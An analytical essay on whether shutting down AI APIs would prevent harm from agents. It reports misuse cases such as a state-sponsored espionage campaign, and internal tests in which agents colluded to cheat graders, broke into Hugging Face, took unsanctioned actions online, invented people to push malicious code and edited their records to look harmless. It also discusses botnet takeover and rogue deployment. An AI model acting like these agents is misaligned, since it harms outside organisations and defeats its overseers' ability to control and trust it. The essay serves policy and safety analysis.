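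Anthropic trained a new classifier for Fable 5 and says it blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. Blocked requests go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so a programmer's agent may switch to a weaker model partway through a task. If Anthropic is right that other models could already do what the jailbreak allowed, the classifier improved safety very little, and the inconvenience fell mostly on programmers.

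### The effect on customers

The best-documented harm is to security work. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cyber official, told Bloomberg that companies with access to Mythos had been using it to find vulnerabilities and test their defences. The shutdown cut that work short when, she said, defenders had little time left before attackers made full use of such models. She also warned that a ban on foreign nationals could divide security teams that depend on non-US staff. Anthropic had opened Mythos to more than 150 additional organisations earlier that month, but it is not publicly known how many had to stop work.

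There are also no public figures for refunds, lost revenue, or customers who moved to another model. *Claude make Fable 5 permanent* (Willison, 2026) reports that in July Anthropic gave subscribers on two of its cheaper plans a one-time $100 credit as part of a change to how those plans include Fable 5. The announcement did not present the credit as compensation for the shutdown. Anthropic's statement that it had "deployed" the model to "hundreds of millions of people" doesn't show how many of them used Fable 5 or relied on it, so it is a poor guide to the losses.

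Losses from dependence on Fable 5 were probably limited, because it had been on sale for only three days and few businesses could have rebuilt much around it. Shutting down a model that companies had used for a year would probably do more damage. Some customers may still have been unprepared. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warns that companies whose software automatically adopts a provider's latest model may not know which model it is calling. The law firm advised companies to find every tool and agent that could call the two models, then disable or reroute it.

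### Fast removal, little effect on agents

Anthropic removed both models within 4 hours and 39 minutes of receiving the letter, and took more than 18 days to bring Fable 5 back. The removal time is an upper limit on the technical work, because it includes the time the company needed to read the letter and decide how to comply. At the ten actions a minute assumed earlier, one agent could still take 2,790 actions in 4 hours and 39 minutes. More than a day had also passed since Jassy spoke to Bessent.

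Access through resellers took longer to restore. Anthropic reopened Fable 5 on its own services on 1 July and promised to restore it on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms as quickly as possible.

The case provides much less evidence about stopping agents, because the order did not distinguish autonomous use from other use. It applied equally to a foreign student asking Fable 5 one question and to an agent running overnight. Anthropic's other models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available throughout, so agents running on them would not have been interrupted. If the invoice agent ran on Fable 5, its owner could have switched it to one of these models and paid the plumber that evening.

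### The Atlantic Council's proposals

The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, published an analysis arguing that export controls are a poor fit because they normally target a defined use, such as developing a weapon. The June order instead suspended an entire service for a whole class of people. The analysis proposes three reforms that the administration could begin by executive action and that Congress should make lasting through legislation.

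The first is for the Commerce Department to publish its criteria for restricting a model already in use, and for Congress to put them into law. The criteria would specify which capabilities trigger a review, how severe a flaw must be to count as an emergency, how much notice a company gets and how it can appeal. Anthropic is drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners that could help set the threshold for an emergency. The scale would rate a jailbreak on how much capability it adds, how many kinds of attack it enables, how easily someone could use it in an attack and how easily others could find it. A regulator would need to check the ratings itself, because the companies benefit from low ones.

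The second reform would divide the work among agencies. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's model-testing body, would review safety, and the export control bureau could restrict a model only on CAISI's written finding. CISA would supply information about threats. This arrangement might have prevented the June order. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the shutdown and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. But the Atlantic Council notes that CAISI is underfunded and has no confirmed director, and warns that companies may stop sharing information with it if their disclosures can lead to restrictions.

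Under the third reform, the government would need a written finding of "broad, ongoing harm" before it suspended public access to a model. It would have to send the finding to the commerce and intelligence committees in both chambers of Congress within 48 hours, and the order would expire after 30 days unless officials renewed it with new evidence. The June order lasted only 18 days, so the expiry date would not have affected it. The required finding would have mattered more, because Anthropic said nobody had shown it a jailbreak that led to a harmful result. But the standard may be too strict for an emergency power. If officials learned that agents were preparing to attack hospitals, they could not suspend access until the damage began. A standard that also covered serious and imminent harm would work better.

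## Which harms a shutdown would prevent

Closing a model API to customers would stop the agents they run on it, such as an OpenClaw agent that uses the model through the API. A developer's or evaluator's internal agents could keep running, as could any agent whose model runs on hardware outside the provider's control.

Internal agents caused most of the incidents that led to calls for a shutdown in 2026. The best evidence of serious harm by customers' agents comes from 2025.

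### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage campaign that used its models. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company labelled GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a few of them.

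The group built an attack program around Claude Code. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, and Claude did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one typical sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours to find a weakness and prepare an attack, and a person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result and approving the next step. The operation made several requests a second at its peak. Anthropic made these estimates from the volume and timing of requests, and no outside body has published a check of them.

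Anthropic banned the group's accounts as it found them, over the ten days after it detected the campaign. It doesn't say when the campaign began, so the accounts may have been open for much longer. At two requests a second, each hour of delay in banning an account allows another 7,200 requests.

A shutdown of all agentic access on the day of detection would have stopped Claude's part of the campaign at once, including on accounts that Anthropic had not yet found. This is an advantage over a targeted cut-off, because each of the group's tasks looked legitimate in isolation and Anthropic needed days to work out which accounts belonged together. An order that closed the API only to other companies' agent software would not have stopped this campaign, so the shutdown would have had to cover Claude Code too.

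Such a shutdown would have interrupted every other customer's agents for ten days to stop one group sooner. That seems excessive for a handful of intrusions when Anthropic was already shutting down the accounts behind them one by one. It would have been easier to justify if the group had been disabling hospitals and Anthropic could not find the remaining accounts.

Neither response would have removed the people behind the campaign. If Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, the operators would have needed roughly five to ten times as many working hours to do its share themselves, so they could still have spied on a few targets but probably not on 30 at once. They would also no longer have had to check Claude's results, which sometimes included passwords that didn't work or public information presented as a discovery.

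Closing the accounts did not get the intruders out of the organisations they had already entered. Anthropic found signs that the group had passed its access to other teams for longer operations. In one example, Claude had created a user account in a victim's database, and that account would keep working without Claude until the victim found it.

### Other misuse by customers

GTG-1002 was one of many groups. The malware catalogue Malpedia lists 37 labels like "GTG-1002" under Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO calls for slowdown of AI development amid safety concerns* notes that Anthropic had blocked scientists who used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, and had also found scams, surveillance, propaganda and work on conventional weapons.

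Some of this misuse doesn't need an agent. A scientist can ask a chatbot one question at a time, and a shutdown limited to agents wouldn't prevent that. A propagandist can use an ordinary script to request a thousand articles in separate requests, without the model taking any action. Shutting down agentic access would do more against a scam in which the model reads each victim's replies, decides what to write next and sends it.

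Malware can also depend on a hosted model. Ordinary malware carries its instructions with it, but this kind would send a description of the victim's computer to a model and run the commands it returned, which could make the malware harder for antivirus software to recognise. If all copies used the same API key, the provider could cut every copy off from the model by revoking that key, without knowing where the infected computers were. The malware would remain on those computers, however, and anything its author had written into it in advance would still work. Revoking the key would also not affect a version that carried its own small model.

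### Agents that exceed their instructions

A customer's agent can also do harm that nobody intended. Bhushan (2026), in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, distinguishes two ways this happens. In a containment failure, the agent defeats a security control to get access it was not supposed to have. In an authority failure, it uses access it already has to do something outside its task.

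Authority failures are the more likely problem for customers, who tend to give their agents broad access. Summer Yue's OpenClaw agent used the mailbox access she had given it to delete her messages. The invoice agent could pay a stranger without breaking into anything, because the bank login it uses to pay the plumber also lets it pay anyone else.

Closing the API would have stopped both agents at their next request. But a shutdown prevents harm only if somebody notices the problem before all the harm is done. Yue saw her messages disappearing while a shutdown could still have saved the rest. The agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh did most of its damage with a single blog post, so a shutdown afterwards could only have prevented further posts.

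### Instructions that spread between agents

On a forum such as Moltbook, one agent's post becomes part of the input of every agent that reads it. A post might contain an instruction for its readers to send their passwords somewhere and repeat the instruction in their own posts. If enough agents followed it, the instruction would spread from agent to agent.

The standard model of an epidemic shows how many agents a shutdown would have to stop. Let R be the number of other agents to which each affected agent passes the instruction, on average. If providers stop a share s of all agents, and agents read one another's posts more or less at random, the number falls to

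R × (1 − s)

The instruction dies out if R(1 − s) is below 1, which requires s to be greater than 1 − 1/R. If R were 3, for example, providers would need to stop more than two-thirds of the agents. Stopping 90% would reduce R(1 − s) to 0.3, and the instruction would soon disappear. Stopping 60% would reduce it only to 1.2, so the instruction would keep spreading among the agents that still worked, though more slowly.

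Providers therefore wouldn't need to reach every agent. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google powered nearly all of Moltbook, as observers believed, the three together could probably have ended such an outbreak, but one alone might have failed. Before they could safely reopen their APIs, somebody would have to delete the post from the forum, and perhaps from the agents' memory files, or the returning agents would read it again.

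The best-documented case of agents influencing one another at scale involved OpenAI's internal agents, so closing customer access would not have affected it.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. OpenAI's technical report traces the attack to internal tests of how well models could exploit software flaws. The company had tried to isolate the agents from the internet and had turned off some safeguards to measure their full ability. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, so many may have been impossible. Agents that could not solve a task in the intended way looked for other ways to pass.

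For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two staff from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI for six days. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had improvised a message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined the attack, which the Redwood researcher, Greenblatt (2026), calls an offshoot of the agents' efforts to help each other cheat. WYSO's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026), a report from the US broadcaster NPR, adds that most of those 700 wanted the source code of the software that would grade them.

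Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran commands on 41 of the workers that process datasets for Hugging Face's users. They gained administrator-level access to some of its systems and copied four private code repositories and a limited amount of internal data. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, later sued OpenAI. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026) reports his claim that Hugging Face's security team needed two weeks to repair the damage.

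Closing the API to every customer at the start of July would not have prevented the attack. The main attacker was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release and that only a small number of its staff used. GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could pay to use, also took part, but the copies involved were running inside the tests with reduced safeguards. OpenAI's customers had no part in the attack, and the company says the attack did not affect their data or the availability of its products.

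Stopping the internal tests early enough would have prevented it. OpenAI's account shows two occasions when it might have done so:

- On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about the agents' activity. Staff linked it to the tests and advised that they didn't need to stop them.
- On 5 July, after an outage, staff found that agents had gained administrator access to a shared software service. They took the service offline and made changes, and the tests resumed on 7 July.

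The break-in began on 11 July, two weeks after the first alert. OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in only on 20 July, a week after it had ended, and began shutting down the tests that day. On 25 July the company stopped all training and inference involving the research model. It now accepts that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. OpenAI could have stopped the agents at any point, but the people who saw the first alert did not recognise how serious it was.

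The attack on Hugging Face needed surprisingly few actions. Bonta's lawsuit cites 17,600, according to Infobae, or about 25 for each of the 700 agents. At the ten actions a minute assumed in earlier examples, an agent would take 25 in two and a half minutes. The actual agents spread theirs over several days and shared what they learned, so OpenAI needed to stop all the test runs at once, because stopping any one agent would have achieved little.

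### Tests that reached real people

Days after the Hugging Face attack, agents at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also acted against outsiders. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, they were taking part in a routine cybersecurity evaluation, with open internet access and some safety filters disabled. Willison (2026) quotes a passage from AISI's technical report that dates the activity to between 25 and 28 July.

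In 10 of 122 runs across two challenges, or about 8%, the agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* attributes 17 of the actions to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two to GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to persuade a volunteer to approve it. The attempts failed, and AISI knows of no real-world harm.

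Bhushan classes this as an authority failure, because AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access. According to Pinsent Masons, the institute had not told them explicitly what they must not do there. On the day it detected the activity, AISI ended the tests and disabled access to the models for all its own users. The cut-off was made by the organisation running the agents and affected no customers.

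Anthropic reported breaches during evaluations too. Claude models reached the internet from test setups that third parties had provided. Down To Earth's *Cyber attacks?* reports that the models broke into three organisations and that Meta disclosed a similar incident.

Closing API access only to customers would not have stopped any of these evaluations. A provider could also cut off evaluators who use models on its servers, but it would then lose the tests that revealed the behaviour. AISI learned what Mythos 5 might do on the open internet by running the model there. Tighter limits on what test agents can reach would address the danger more directly.

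### More incidents at OpenAI

The number of known cases at OpenAI grew steadily through the autumn. Outside researchers reported that OpenAI agents had been using an old German-language wiki as a message board since May. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) describes how the agents imitated the name of a site administrator. The researchers concluded that OpenAI had known about the activity but not disclosed it. The company did not respond to NPR's questions.

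In September OpenAI began disclosing incidents under a new framework. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) covered the first batch. A month later, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reported others involving financial, medical and government data. OpenAI rated two of them "critical" but had taken months to discover or disclose them.

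Bonta's lawsuit, filed on 16 November, alleges that OpenAI lost control of agents at least 80 times in internal tests and disclosed only 27 of these cases. In one case, agents allegedly entered a foreign government's databases containing health information. No court has ruled on these claims. OpenAI denies neglecting safety and argues that all large developers face such risks, according to Inc. Russia's news page (2026).

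If these failures happened in internal tests, as the lawsuit alleges, closing customer access would have prevented none of them. The disclosure delays also make it hard for a regulator to order an internal shutdown in time, because the regulator can't act on an incident that only the developer knows about.

### Evidence from tests and a remedy for customers

Much of the case for recalling agents rests on these internal incidents. In September, *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands* (Marcus, 2026) cited an Axios report that OpenAI and other developers had recorded at least tens of thousands of incidents, most of them not known to have caused real-world harm. Marcus took the report as further grounds for a recall. But the first cases he names, Hugging Face and the German wiki, involved agents that were never on the market.

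Marcus could reasonably reply that customers rent models from the same companies, trained in much the same way, and that the tests show what those models might do. OpenAI found that cheating and attempts to probe the surrounding systems had become more common during training runs that led to its research model, partly because training sometimes rewarded this behaviour. Similar training could lead a commercial model to behave in similar ways.

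OpenAI responds that its products have protections the tests lacked. After the attack, it measured how often a model tried to compromise outside systems during the same kind of test. It found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran in the ChatGPT harness with ChatGPT's standing instructions. The company also says that a second model, which reviews risky tool calls in Codex, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs it examined.

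These preliminary results come from OpenAI itself and apply best to people who use its own products. An OpenClaw owner who rents the same model through the API supplies their own harness and instructions. OpenAI could still block dangerous cybersecurity requests on its servers, but it couldn't make the owner's harness ask before acting. The incidents therefore give some reason to restrict customers' agents, particularly those with few checks of their own, but a much stronger reason to control the internal tests in which the failures happened.

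### Amodei's warning

The most feared case goes well beyond these incidents. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, warned in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thought the damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars and would grow if AI became more powerful without the necessary guardrails.

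His dates run from March to September 2027. He assumes a swarm about as misaligned with what people want as the one that attacked Hugging Face, but much more capable. He expects the greater capabilities because AI systems are increasingly helping to build their successors. The forecast would be wrong if that progress slowed, or if developers made their models better behaved or contained them better before then. Amodei proposes slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety work can catch up.

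The July attack supports parts of this account. The agents cooperated on a large scale, and in under 13 hours they went from running commands in one part of Hugging Face's systems to having administrative access across several. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, wrote that compared with incidents six months earlier, the attack felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She was referring to a takeover in which AI systems first take control of the AI company.

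But the step from one company to the entire internet is very large. The agents attacked a platform connected to their tests, using login details that people had left exposed and flaws they found themselves. A botnet like the one Amodei describes would have to survive while security companies, governments and millions of computer owners tried to remove it. Six months seems short for that step, though the speed of progress during 2026 makes it hard to rule out.

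### Are the agents "rogue"?

Some critics think talk of rogue agents misdescribes what happened. Techdirt's Glyn Moody calls it an unhelpful anthropomorphism that hides more important issues. Business Today's *AI safety warning* says the agents were not necessarily "trying to escape" in a human sense, but had found weaknesses in their surroundings while pursuing a goal. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the attack, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously while it explored what it could do.

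This reply fits OpenAI's test, in which the company gave its agents tasks that may have been impossible, let them work for a very long time and left them a way to exchange messages. OpenAI describes the result as an outlier. On that view, the agents pursued the goal they had been trained towards, and the remedy is better-designed tests.

Other evidence makes the agents' conduct harder to treat as an innocent misunderstanding. Some wrote that people had not approved their actions but went ahead anyway. According to WYSO, at most six agents considered alerting a person, and none did. At AISI, an agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless after someone publicly questioned its code contribution. AISI's tests also used different challenges and mainly another company's model, so OpenAI's unusual setup can't explain all of this conduct.

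What agents can reach matters more to the case for a shutdown than their motives do. A botnet that agents built to pass a test would do as much damage as one they built out of hostility. The dispute over the word "rogue" affects who should bear the blame, and a company has an interest in a term that suggests its agents escaped its control. But the dispute is no reason to think Amodei's swarm is impossible.

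### Before and after a model leaves its developer's servers

Botnets could differ in how much they depend on the AI model's developer. If the hijacked computers only carried out commands, and the model writing those commands ran on the developer's servers, the developer could stop the planning by refusing to run the model. The computers would remain infected and could still follow commands they had already received, but the model would send no new ones.

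The developer would lose that power if agents copied the model's parameters and ran them elsewhere. In September, Alexander Meinke of Apollo Research, an AI safety research company, asked whether any developer's agents had set up such a "rogue deployment", inside or outside the developer's own systems. He complained that the public has to rely on developers to investigate this thoroughly and report it honestly.

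Running a leading model on hijacked home computers would be difficult. A model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, would take up about 1,000 gigabytes. It would fit on 13 specialised chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, but would need 63 home computers with 16 gigabytes of suitable memory each. Each token, a short piece of text, would have to pass through all 63 computers in turn. If each transfer over the internet took 30 milliseconds, one token would take about 1.9 seconds to produce, and a tool call of 500 tokens would take nearly 16 minutes.

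A large botnet could run thousands of such groups at once, so slow copies might still do harm. Stolen cloud accounts would be a greater danger, because they give access to the right chips. The agents in July obtained some login details for cloud services at Hugging Face.

The effect of a shutdown therefore depends heavily on its timing. Before any model parameters leave the company, the developer can stop the internal runs, secure the stored copies and cancel every credential the agents might hold. OpenAI did much of this with its research model in late July. Closing customer access at that stage would do little against a swarm inside the company, although it could stop a criminal customer from building a botnet with a rented model.

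Even an internal shutdown works only if the developer still controls its own systems. On 19 July, agents gained administrator access to part of the infrastructure where OpenAI ran its tests, but they didn't prevent the company from shutting the tests down. If agents gained the same control over the inference servers and the system that stops them, an order to the company might have no effect, in which case somebody would have to disconnect the machines.

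Once copies are running elsewhere, closing the original API can only remove any help they still get from hosted models, for instance through stolen keys. Cloud companies would have to find the accounts running the copies, and owners of hijacked computers would have to remove the copies from their machines. A broad shutdown could slow this work. Anthropic's investigators used Claude extensively to analyse data from the GTG-1002 campaign, and OpenAI used its own models to search its systems for weaknesses after July. If an order stopped all agentic access during an outbreak, defenders would lose these tools while the copies kept running.

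A law that applies only after proof of great damage would therefore be a poor defence against this danger. Hundreds of billions of dollars is at least 2,000 times the $100 million threshold in the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill's separate trigger for models that pursue unintended goals would be more useful if it covered internal agents and somebody reported the incident in time.

### The incidents compared

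The answers below assume that the provider closed access to all customers' agents when the trouble began, and left internal agents and evaluators alone.

| Incident | Who ran the agents | Would the closure have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 espionage campaign, 2025 | A state-sponsored group with customer accounts | Largely. Claude's work would have ended, but the operators could have continued more slowly |
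| Deletion of Summer Yue's email, February 2026 | A customer | Yes, from the agent's next request |
| Blog post attacking Scott Shambaugh, 2026 | A customer, if the agent used a rented model | Only further posts |
| Messages on a German wiki, from May 2026 | OpenAI, according to outside researchers | No, if the agents were internal |
| Attack on Hugging Face, July 2026 | OpenAI, in internal tests | No |
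| Access to a foreign government's health data | OpenAI, according to California's lawsuit | No, if the allegation is correct |
| Breaches of three organisations by Claude models | Anthropic, in evaluations using third-party setups | No |
| 19 unsanctioned actions in AISI's tests, July 2026 | AISI, an evaluator | No |
| Amodei's feared botnet, if the model ran on hijacked hardware | Nobody with a provider account | No |

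## Where users and agents would go instead

A shutdown stops an agent only until its owner connects the harness to another model. If Anthropic closed its API, the owner of the invoice agent could rent a model from OpenAI or Google. If every American provider closed its API, the owner could use a Chinese provider or run an open-weight model on rented or private hardware. How much harm a shutdown prevents depends largely on how much switching costs and how much less capable the replacement model is.

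### Another provider

Moving to another provider takes little money or skill. The owner of an agent that handles invoices, for example, needs only a new account and API key, and the agent would probably work about as well as before. A large business would also have to test its agents again, because a new model may phrase tool calls differently or fail to follow an instruction that the old one followed.

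Some businesses prepare for losing access to a model. The security firm Hacktron, which uses AI agents to look for flaws in software, wanted an alternative in case a leading model came under export controls or its provider quietly restricted it. *Open-Weight Models Are Catching Up*, by Pedhapati, Jaiswal and Maini, describes how the firm tested eight models in the same harness on one web application to see how many of 15 known flaws each would find. The open-weight models came close to the best closed ones, though one small application is a limited test.

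Switching to another provider is probably at least as easy for honest businesses as for offenders. Offenders don't have to approve suppliers or sign contracts, but they have to get past the new provider's monitoring. Offenders whom a provider has banned may still get in with stolen keys or false accounts.

### A provider in another country

An American shutdown order would not bind Z.ai, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, and switching to its models could save money. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares the cost of a long simulated cyberattack that used 100 million tokens. At the developers' advertised prices, it cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek V4-Pro also made the least progress in the attack. On shorter tasks that Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 both solved every time,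 Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 $6.12.

Moving to a service in China favours offenders over honest users. A bank or hospital may have a legal duty not to send its customers' data there, whereas a criminal is unlikely to care. A business could avoid part of the problem by renting GLM from a European company that hosts it. But an order that covered every provider in a country would also close the companies there that host open-weight models.

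### Rented or owned hardware

Users who can't rent a model can still rent chips and run one themselves. The trillion-parameter model in the botnet example needs 13 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. If the chips come in machines of eight, the user needs two machines. At an assumed rent of $2.50 per chip per hour, the two machines would cost $40 an hour, or $960 a day. Buying them at an assumed $30,000 per chip would cost $480,000, not including electricity and staff.

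Renting machines to run an agent is very expensive for a small user. At AISI's figure of $46 per 100 million tokens for GLM-5.2, the invoice agent would cost about 2 cents per invoice if it used 50,000 tokens on each. A firm that paid 100 invoices a day using its own rented machines would spend $9.60 per invoice. Its costs would match the $46 price only if it used about 2.1 billion tokens a day.

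Storing each parameter in half a byte would fit the model on one machine and halve the rent, usually with some loss of quality. Users could also run a much smaller model on a good home computer. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, as of August 2025, models that fit on consumer graphics chips were a year or less behind the best models in performance. That might be good enough for tasks such as paying a plumber.

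Self-hosting also takes skill. Somebody has to install the inference software, spread the model across the chips, make tool calls work and keep everything running. A large company has engineers for this, and a state-backed espionage group can hire them. A dental practice probably can't, and neither can most petty criminals. A move to self-hosting therefore favours well-funded users, whether honest or not.

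### How far behind open-weight models are

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. It used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the highest-scoring open-weight model and found the last date when the best closed model was not significantly better than that model.

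That comparison was lenient towards open models. Epoch AI recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and counted an open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. If an open model had needed the higher score outright, the average lag would have been six months. The true gap may be larger still, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and developers of closed models don't always release their best ones.

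AISI's estimate, from July 2026, covers only cyber skills. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. AISI also had models attack a simulated company network, a 32-step job that AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests. In 2025, AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months.

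Newer estimates are in the same range. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, and CAISI judged in September that it was about four months behind on cyber tasks. Kumari (2026) notes in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that the comparison included American models open only to vetted users. The gap was therefore smaller between GLM-5.3 and the models an ordinary customer could rent. The most recent figure, from October, comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which used a cyber version of Epoch AI's index. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports the research firm Lyptus's separate estimate of 5.7 months.

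A lag in months shows roughly when open-weight models will reach the level of today's closed models, but not how much worse an agent would perform on the day its owner switched to an open-weight model. In direct comparisons, the gap varies widely by task. FrontierSWE sets difficult software projects, ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known browser flaws into working attacks, and the security firm Irregular tests multi-stage attacks.

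| Test | Open-weight model | Closed model | Open result as a share of closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierSWE "dominance" score, reported by KrASIA | GLM-5.3: 78% | Claude Fable 5: 88% | 0.89 |
| ExploitBench, complete attacks in Anthropic's tests, reported by Kumari | GLM-5.3: 50 of 410 | Claude Mythos Preview: 56 of 410 | 0.89 |
| ExploitBench, overall score, reported by CAISI and The Decoder | Kimi K3: 32% | Leading US models: 76% | 0.42 |
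| Irregular's attack scenarios | GLM-5.3: 3 of 13 | GPT-6 Astra: 9 of 10 | 0.26 |

The last row comes from The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, which notes that the two models did not face identical tests. Mythos Preview dates from April, so the second row compares GLM-5.3 with a closed model already several months old. Even so, an owner who switched would probably lose little on office work and programming but much more on long, difficult attacks. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, likewise judge GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's commercial success.

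### An estimate of the harm prevented

A simple formula combines coverage, switching and lost capability:

share of harm prevented = a × (1 − s × q)

Here a is the share of harmful agent activity on the APIs that close, s is the share of that activity that moves elsewhere, and q is how effective the substitute is compared with the original.

As an invented example, let a be 0.6, s be 0.5 and q be 0.7. Of every 100 units of harm, 60 come from agents on the closed APIs. Half of that activity stops, which prevents 30 units. The other half moves to models that are 70% as effective, which prevents another 9 units. In total, the shutdown prevents 39% of the harm.

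The other cases below are also invented. They show how the result depends on who takes part and how long the shutdown lasts.

| Invented case | a | s | q | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One provider closes | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 4% |
| Several providers close (the example above) | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 39% |
| Every major American provider closes | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 61% |
| Major providers in other countries close too | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 79% |
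| Only American providers close, a year later | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 16% |

A single provider that shuts down access alone achieves very little, because its customers can move to an equally good model in minutes. When all the major providers act together, they cover more of the harmful activity and leave fewer alternatives, all of them weaker models. The last row assumes that after a year more offenders have learned to use these substitutes, and that the substitutes have caught up with the models that were shut down.

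Nobody has measured s for a shutdown of this kind, because no major provider has yet closed its API to all agents. The June 2026 order provides little evidence, since most customers could use another Anthropic model. Benchmarks give a rough idea of q. The value of a is also uncertain, because providers report some of the misuse they find but can't see harmful agents on private hardware. That value would be much lower if the total included harm by developers' internal agents.

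With the other values from the first example, the shutdown prevents 56% of the harm if s is 0.1 but only 22% if s is 0.9, so the uncertainty about s matters a great deal. The share s has to be measured by the harm that offenders who move were doing, not by how many of them move. If one offender in ten moves, but those who move were doing half the damage, s is 0.5. The most capable offenders are the most likely to move, so a count of closed accounts would make a shutdown look more successful than it was.

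### Getting everyone to act together

Each provider has a reason to keep its agentic API open while its competitors close theirs, because it would gain their customers. A government could remove that incentive among domestic providers by ordering all of them to close their APIs to agents, but the AI Kill Switch Act would bind only the company that had the incident.

Foreign developers are a bigger obstacle. *Red Lines* (2026), an American report on Chinese AI, counts at least seven Chinese developers with open-weight systems that are good at agent tasks. A joint shutdown by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would leave all of these systems available. An agreement with China could close the developers' own APIs and might delay future releases, but downloaded copies would remain.

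There are few signs of such coordination. The Chinese developer Z.ai was willing to delay GLM-5.3 by two weeks for extra safety tests, according to The Straits Times. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing the cyber risks of leading models does not yet seem to cover open ones.

### Whether a few months are worth having

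If open-weight models match the capability of today's closed models in four to seven months, a shutdown can withhold that capability for only about that long. A sceptic would call the measure pointless, because honest users would lose their agents while offenders would have equally good ones once open-weight models caught up.

Anthropic's experience with Mythos Preview is the main evidence on the other side. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) explain in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the company limited the model's release to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before GLM-5.3 gave everyone similar abilities about four months later. Anthropic has an interest in concluding that the delay helped defenders, since it sells closed models and made the decision to limit the release. But AISI, which doesn't sell models,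 also describes the lag as time for defenders to prepare.

Finding a vulnerability protects users only once they receive the fix. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for Firefox that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. The model produced a working attack with about $1,000 of computing power. The months gained are therefore worth much less if software companies keep finding flaws faster than they can deliver fixes.

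The months would also matter less if no disaster followed them. In early October the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had come out with open weights in April. He expected attacks to grow faster, not a sudden collapse, and saw little public evidence that GLM-5.3 had changed much. A wave of reports of critical software flaws, known as "Black October", followed. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely keeps his view but admits he is nervous about it. The wave doesn't settle the question, because defenders looking for flaws to fix would also produce more reports.

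A delay of a few months seems worthwhile when defenders can use it, as they did with Mythos Preview. But Anthropic gave those defenders access to the model while keeping it from others. A full shutdown of agents would leave defenders with open-weight models, such as GLM-5.2, which Hugging Face used to help defend itself in July. These models can be useful, but attackers would have them too, so defenders would gain time without having a model that attackers lacked.

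### What providers would no longer see

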